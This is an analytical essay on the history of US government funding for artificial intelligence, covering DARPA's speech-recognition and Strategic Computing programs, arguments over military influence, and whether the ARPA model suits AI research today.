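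The most important result came from two students, James and Janet Baker, who had moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had the computers and speech experts they needed. Most groups in the program tried to give the machine knowledge about English grammar, the speaker and the subject, but the Bakers relied on statistics. Their program, Dragon, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a recording produced by a hidden sequence of sounds or words and calculates which sequence is most probable. The method owed much to mathematicians and engineers outside AI. Dragon soon began to outperform its competitors, and Harpy was its successor.

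The Bakers finished their doctorates in 1975 and went to work at IBM, then at an Exxon subsidiary. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 and gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a dictation program for ordinary computers that recognized continuous speech and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a competing program that August, and together the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

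It took 22 years to get from the Bakers' doctoral work to a product for the general public. DARPA funded the early work, largely withdrew for about eight years, and then resumed funding. Anyone who judged the program by its 1976 demonstrations would have missed most of its value, which is a good argument for patient funding.

The harm done by the interruption is harder to judge. At IBM, the Bakers' 1,000-word program needed about an hour of a large computer's time to decode one sentence. Uninterrupted money from DARPA might have improved the methods, but it could not have produced a fast enough desktop computer in 1980. IBM and others also kept the research going, so the story is better evidence for long-term funding in general than for long-term funding by one agency.

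When DARPA resumed its speech program, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards let everyone see which methods worked, and groups from around the world quickly adopted the best ones. The National Research Council adds that this may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried. That was a drawback, since the Bakers' method had itself once been an outlier.

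### Strategic Computing

The narrow mission later brought AI far more money. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and the computers it would need. Robert Kahn, IPTO's director, wanted to build a broad base of technology and let applications follow, while Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted specific applications to drive the research. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that Congress would fund the program only if it had concrete objectives and milestones, so the published plan followed Cooper's approach. It called for a pilot's assistant for the Air Force, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy.

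Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The National Research Council gives these figures, which include Strategic Computing:

| Year | Basic research ($ million) | Applied research ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 68% |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 69% |

Applied work took a growing share of the budget, but spending on basic AI research also nearly doubled. A mission that politicians could understand seems to have increased the whole budget, including funding for research with no promised product. The split is somewhat uncertain because officials had discretion over what to call basic or applied. About 60 percent of Strategic Computing's money was for industry, much of it for established defense contractors, so universities did not benefit in proportion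 to the total.

One application DARPA never delivered was the Pilot's Associate, a set of five expert systems meant to work together in the cockpit. They were to cover the mission plan, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version in a simulator. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing.

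The planners had counted on faster computers, which could solve that problem but not the others. Gilliam, writing for the Good Science Project, explains that the program could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would lead, and the project's prospects had faded by about 1991. Two Air Force officers who worked on the project wrote that year that it had often needed "nonexistent technology". They saw this as part of the program's purpose, because the attempt showed researchers which problems still needed work.

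The Navy's battle-management project went better. Its developers tested their programs at Pearl Harbor on the same data that the fleet's headquarters received, and naval officers told them what to fix. By 1987 the system could cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The Air Force was also an enthusiastic customer for the Pilot's Associate, but that was not enough to make the project succeed. The difference suggests that a military customer helps most when the underlying technology is nearly ready.

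Strategic Computing never produced the general machine intelligence it aimed for. Salisbury finds more success in speech recognition and language understanding than in vision or general-purpose expert systems. She writes that DARPA stopped mentioning the program in annual reports and testimony to Congress after 1988. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Roland and Shiman's count of at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program.

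AI brought the military some large benefits. According to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a former ARPA director said that one program, which helped plan the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War, justified everything the agency had spent on AI. The association had an obvious interest in repeating the claim.

### Did military money shape the field?

Some scholars think the military influenced more than budgets and deadlines. The historian Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that ARPA's influence made AI part of an impossible effort to enclose the United States in a protective bubble of high technology. He believed that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped even Licklider's vision of interactive computing.

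In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) make the related argument that the label "basic research" in recent Defense Department funding lets academics avoid moral questions about what their research is for, while steering them toward military problems. They collected 7,187 documents from the department's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. Calls for "basic research" often mentioned military ends. A fellowship for "blue sky" work, for example, also required a connection to long-term national security needs.

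They also found that new techniques such as generative adversarial networks appeared in the calls for proposals soon after becoming prominent in universities, so the officials were apparently following academic fashion as well as directing it. A call for proposals shows what a funder hoped to get, which may be quite different from what researchers did with the money.

Haigh takes nearly the opposite view, and is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the Cold War's enormous spending to their own obsessions. Minsky reportedly thought Defense Department money did less intellectual harm than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT and later became a critic of the field, wrote that if AI was the military's servant, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

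Haigh's view fits the 1960s well, when Newell's group at Carnegie could carry on with its own research. Even then, IPTO influenced the field by deciding which groups would have large computers and many students. The word "boondoggle" does not fit the years after 1974, when Stanford was reorienting its vision research to suit ARPA, its work on formal reasoning was in trouble for lack of a defense use, and IPTO was putting money into a sonar project that used Feigenbaum's methods.

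## Does the history support a model for funding AI today?

People who design research agencies often point to IPTO as proof that their approach works. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. IPTO caused many of the early advances in AI.
2. It succeeded because of how it managed research, more than because the field was young, Cold War budgets were large or few people checked its work.
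3. Other agencies can repeat those practices.
4. AI today is enough like AI in the 1960s for the practices to work again.

### Who uses the history

The National Research Council draws on Norberg and O'Neill's book, quoting it on what Licklider funded and citing it on Roberts's AI program. The council's main lesson is that federal money can establish a new discipline, because it can support risky research for a long time and bring enough people and machines together. Based on the history of speech recognition, it also recommends funding competing approaches, including ones outside the mainstream. The council worked mostly from published accounts and interviews and used few original records, so its agreement with the book is not independent confirmation.

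Eric Gilliam, who writes histories for people founding research agencies, credits the book and its authors' interviews. In *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, Gilliam (2025) finds only two constants in the agency's history, a clear customer and trust in individuals with a vision rather than in review panels. The amount of oversight, the people who set the goals and the time allowed for results all changed between periods.

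Azoulay and colleagues drew their account of the ARPA model from sources including the National Research Council's report and Roland and Shiman's history, but they do not cite Norberg and O'Neill. They describe what DARPA has in common with ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version, first funded in 2009. Their model is therefore general, and IPTO is only a small part of the evidence for it.

Other writers use only the legend, which leaves out most of the failures. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces the internet to Licklider's work in the 1960s. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a former program manager, says DARPA "literally invented the modern world". Haddad's *Funding the future*, an article for the 250th anniversary of the United States, goes from the ARPANET to today's AI without mentioning IPTO.

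Some recent proposals resemble IPTO without citing it. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, mentions the internet and modern computing as results of federal research but names neither IPTO nor the book. It proposes "X-Labs", independent research institutions with flexible block grants of $10 million to $50 million a year. According to *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), the National Science Foundation launched a $1.5 billion program of the same name in 2026. That July, White House science adviser Kratsios recommended both long-term grants and new ARPAs whose program managers could make bold bets (*Science*, 2026).

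### Did IPTO cause the advances?

AI started without IPTO, and partly without the government. The National Research Council traces the field to two 1950 papers on computer chess by Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. In 1955 Shannon, McCarthy, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth. The foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own researchers. Before IPTO existed, McCarthy also developed LISP, a programming language whose automatic memory management later influenced Java and other languages.

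The best answer to this objection is that IBM's interest in AI then cooled. An internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against supporting the field broadly. The Rockefeller grant had covered only one summer. Private sponsors helped to start AI, but they were not offering to pay for large machines and dozens of students. IPTO clearly made the field bigger, but it is harder to say which ideas would not have appeared without it.

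To answer this question, a historian would need a comparison, such as similar researchers who worked at the same time without IPTO's money. Azoulay and colleagues explain that any ARPA is hard to evaluate this way because one great success can justify many failures, so a fair test would have to count very rare events over decades. In a narrower comparison they report, MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies. They also report that ARPA-E's awards produced patents more often than similar awards from the rest of the Energy Department, and publications at least as often. The funder evidently affects how researchers work, but these comparisons do not measure breakthroughs or cover the 1960s.

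Another doubt is that an agency may be able to do little until a technology is ready. The writer Gwern Branwen (2018) draws this conclusion from Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, arguing in *ARPA and SCI* that a small agency can exploit technology that is just becoming practical but usually cannot make it practical. Strategic Computing's planners expected faster computers to run expert systems with 30,000 rules. The computers arrived, but the expert systems did not scale up, partly because nobody could write down and organize that much of an expert's knowledge. Neural networks could have used the extra power, but in the 1980s computers were still thousands of times too slow for them and datasets thousands of times too small.

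Branwen's reading is plausible for expert systems, and Roland and Shiman seem to have reached a similar view somewhat reluctantly. But unlike IPTO's early AI contracts, Strategic Computing had deadlines and promised working military systems. Roland and Shiman concluded that the best approach to basic research is to develop a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. IPTO had done roughly that in the 1960s, so the failure of Strategic Computing is weak evidence against patient funding.

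An agency may also help a technology mature by keeping people working on it. The self-driving vehicles that DARPA funded in the 1980s were slow and easily confused by shadows, but Branwen sees them as forerunners of the agency's later races for driverless cars. A Stanford team won the 2005 race, and Google then recruited the team to start its own project, as Haddad reports. This progress took about twenty years, and computers improved enormously in that time for other reasons, so DARPA deserves only part of the credit.

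### Were its management practices the reason?

IPTO's treatment of its AI laboratories was quite different from what people now call the ARPA model:

| | IPTO's AI contracts in the 1960s | The ARPA model of Azoulay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | The laboratory, within a broad area | The program manager, who then invites proposals |
| Targets | Few and loose | Specific technical goals |
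| Length of support | Many years, through renewals | Often about three years for a project |
| Supervision | Some reports and meetings | Frequent reviews, with power to change or cancel a project |

Azoulay and colleagues would probably not recommend their model for AI as it stood in 1962. They say the model needs a mission with measurable goals, and they doubt it would suit the government's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. Early research on machine intelligence had the same problem. They also suggest that the model's parts work best together. IPTO's AI program did well without one of those parts, active management, so its record is poor evidence for the model as a whole.

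Medical research provides better support for IPTO's approach. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chooses people instead of projects and lets them change direction. In an earlier study that Azoulay and colleagues cite, the institute's researchers published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose federal grants had set aims. This supports giving good researchers freedom, though perhaps only those with strong records. It does not support tying their funding to a military or other practical mission, since the institute did not need one.

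Gilliam shows that IPTO's directors often chose its goals in the early decades, although admirers of DARPA usually praise the program managers. Many program managers carried out someone else's plan but were free to decide how. An agency that lets every manager pursue a separate vision is therefore copying a later DARPA.

It is hard to tell how much of IPTO's success came from its practices and how much from the youth of computing. Azoulay and colleagues describe technologies as following an S-curve, in which effort brings slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then little. They think the ARPA model works best near the start of the curve. If so, IPTO's success depended on working in a young field, and the same practices might achieve much less in a mature one.

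The 1980s offer a rough test of whether money mattered more than freedom, because DARPA's computing budget grew while the rules tightened. The managers disagreed about the result, though their opinions don't measure what the research produced. Paul Losleben had twice his old budget but said he was "accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom to build the program". Ronald Ohlander's budget rose from $14 million to $55 million, and he thought the extra money gave him more opportunities than the paperwork took away.

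Defenders of IPTO can reply that other military offices also had Cold War money and a young technology, and often did badly with them. Frank Heart led the work on the ARPANET at Bolt, Beranek and Newman. In a 1990 interview that Gilliam quotes, he said that the network went from contract to working system in nine months, while other military computer projects ran over by a factor of ten. He blamed officials who wrote long lists of requirements for technology they did not understand and then took the lowest bid. If Heart was right, large budgets and good timing cannot fully explain IPTO's success. However, he declined to name the failed projects. The ARPANET also had a definite goal, which AI research lacked, so the case for IPTO's management is stronger for networking than for AI.

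Gilliam now puts more weight on the people who received the money. In his newsletter, FreakTakes, he argues that ARPA's exceptional projects usually came from exceptional contractors, such as Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He has an interest in this conclusion, because he is trying to raise $10 million for a fund to create more organizations like it. Still, the conclusion fits the history of AI, in which Newell, Simon and McCarthy had done important work before IPTO funded them.

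### Can other agencies repeat the practices?

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 made it much harder for IPTO to arrange projects informally. The act put far more of DARPA's contracts up for formal competition and limited contact between officials and possible contractors. Related legislation required agencies to advertise purchases above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids. Conversations that had helped managers plan programs could now look like collusion. According to Gilliam, awards that had taken days or weeks increasingly took months.

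Ohlander ran into these limits when he planned the computer vision research for the Army's self-driving vehicle. He could ask researchers to help write the plan but not discuss which of them would do what, because they were now competitors. He had to hope the winners would cooperate. The main contractor, Martin Marietta, concentrated on passing its scheduled demonstrations and showed little interest in the universities' newest methods. DARPA dropped the company after the first phase. Gilliam thinks the new rules made these problems worse but may not have caused them.

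DARPA's staff soon found a way around part of the 1984 law. A request for proposals normally tells bidders what the government wants to buy. Stephen Squires, a program manager, devised a notice that instead described an area of interest and invited ideas, so researchers could again help to shape a program. It developed into the broad agency announcement. DARPA can also use "other transactions", agreements outside the usual contracting rules. Azoulay and colleagues report that its managers can commit millions of dollars "practically overnight", so the law evidently did not end fast funding for good.

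ARPA-E has copied the practices more cautiously. It asks outside experts to score proposals, since clean energy is more exposed to political attack than defense. Its program directors can ignore the scores, and often do. About half of the projects it funded from 2009 to 2015 would have been rejected if average scores had decided. A civilian agency can therefore give its staff real discretion, though this does not show that they chose better than the reviewers.

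The practices also spread when people change jobs. Adam Russell worked at DARPA and at its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, helped to set up ARPA-H, the US health research agency, and now runs the National Science Foundation's X-Labs. Hiring experienced staff is probably the easiest way to pass on habits that no manual describes, but relying on them could recreate the closed circle that critics saw at IPTO. ARPA-H began in 2022, too recently to judge whether it can produce major medical advances.

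Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a closer copy of the early ARPA. Its founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, gives new program directors interviews with Robert Taylor to read before they start. In *An Oral History Interview with ARIA CEO Ilan Gur* (Gilliam, 2025), he described how one of them, the plant physiologist Angie Burnett, built a program on synthetic plants. She brought about 50 people to a workshop, and most of them knew only about five of the others. None of the synthetic biologists had talked to the plant scientists before. At least two researchers who had thought plants were a waste of time later formed collaborations in the area.

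ARIA also funds people IPTO might have missed. Postdoctoral researchers who win an award can set up a new, independent organization to receive it instead of going through a university. FreakTakes reports that a few small contract research groups won more money from ARIA in one year than all the laboratories at Cambridge combined. But this compares funding rather than results, and ARIA had been funding projects for less than two years. Gur says that venture capitalists wait for a wave and then surf it, whereas ARIA should create the wave. Branwen would doubt that an agency can usually do this, and ARIA is still too new to test his view.

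ARIA's example supports the defenders on one point, that a legislature can remove the legal obstacles. Good staff and patience are harder to guarantee. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the more freedom an agency gives its managers, the more it depends on their talent. Managers usually leave within three to five years, which brings in new ideas, but they often go before anyone knows whether their programs have succeeded. IPTO supported AI for longer than that because several directors in a row believed in it.

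### Is AI in the same position now?

IPTO had unusual power over AI because few others were paying for it. The National Research Council says DARPA provided most of the nation's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. Even in 1984, DARPA provided about 73 percent of federal AI spending, according to the council's figures.

Companies now have the power IPTO once had. Technology companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI development in 2025, a figure cited in the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* In July 2026, federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program with 278 projects, Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The private figure is about sixty times larger. The two are not strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and the Genesis Mission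 mainly supports the use of AI in science rather than research on AI itself. But no reasonable adjustment for these differences would put a public agency back in IPTO's position.

The change in who pays also affects the case for an ARPA. Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits fields where promising technology struggles to reach the market, such as energy and defense. Chatbots and coding tools reach the market easily. *A New Endless Frontier* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, says industry "now holds the frontier tools". A university laboratory with an X-Labs grant of $50 million a year could not match a leading company's computing power. In the 1960s, by contrast, IPTO could buy a laboratory one of the best machines available.

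But a public funder can be useful without dominating a field. DARPA has continued to influence computer chips even though the military now buys only a small fraction of them. In AI, a public funder could support valuable work that companies leave undone. IFP suggests automated checks of published studies, research on medical treatments that nobody can patent, and neuroscience with no immediate commercial use. It also proposes spending $350 million over five years on a public database of a million peptides, small chains of amino acids that might become new antibiotics. Researchers have only a few thousand tested examples, too few to train a good AI system.

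The database has a strong precedent in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. Researchers began it in 1971 and took more than 50 years to add about 200,000 structures. Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official, told Haddad that Google DeepMind then used AI to predict more than 200 million in about a year. The company could do this partly because public funders had supported slow work with little commercial value. This is a good argument for patient funding, whether or not AI's situation today resembles that of the 1960s.

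Safety research is a less clear case. IFP wants a large federal program on interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Companies have some reason to pay for this themselves, so the argument for federal funding is that they will do too little of it. IFP suggests that defense agencies could coordinate the program because the military needs AI it can rely on, which would make the funding mission-linked, much like IPTO's. But IFP recommends prizes and promises to buy successful methods, because researchers disagree about which approach will work. IPTO faced similar uncertainty about AI and instead gave a few laboratories long-term support. Prizes reward people who can afford to do the work first, so they may suit companies better than universities.

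The Technology Policy Institute doubts that AI needs more targeted public money. It argues that AI grew out of research in other fields, such as B. F. Skinner's experiments on training animals with rewards, which led to reinforcement learning. This argument understates how much IPTO's deliberate support did for AI, but concern about other fields' budgets is fair. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that when the government announced the $5 billion, its science adviser also told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Paying for an AI program by cutting other sciences could weaken some of the fields that might produce new ideas in AI.
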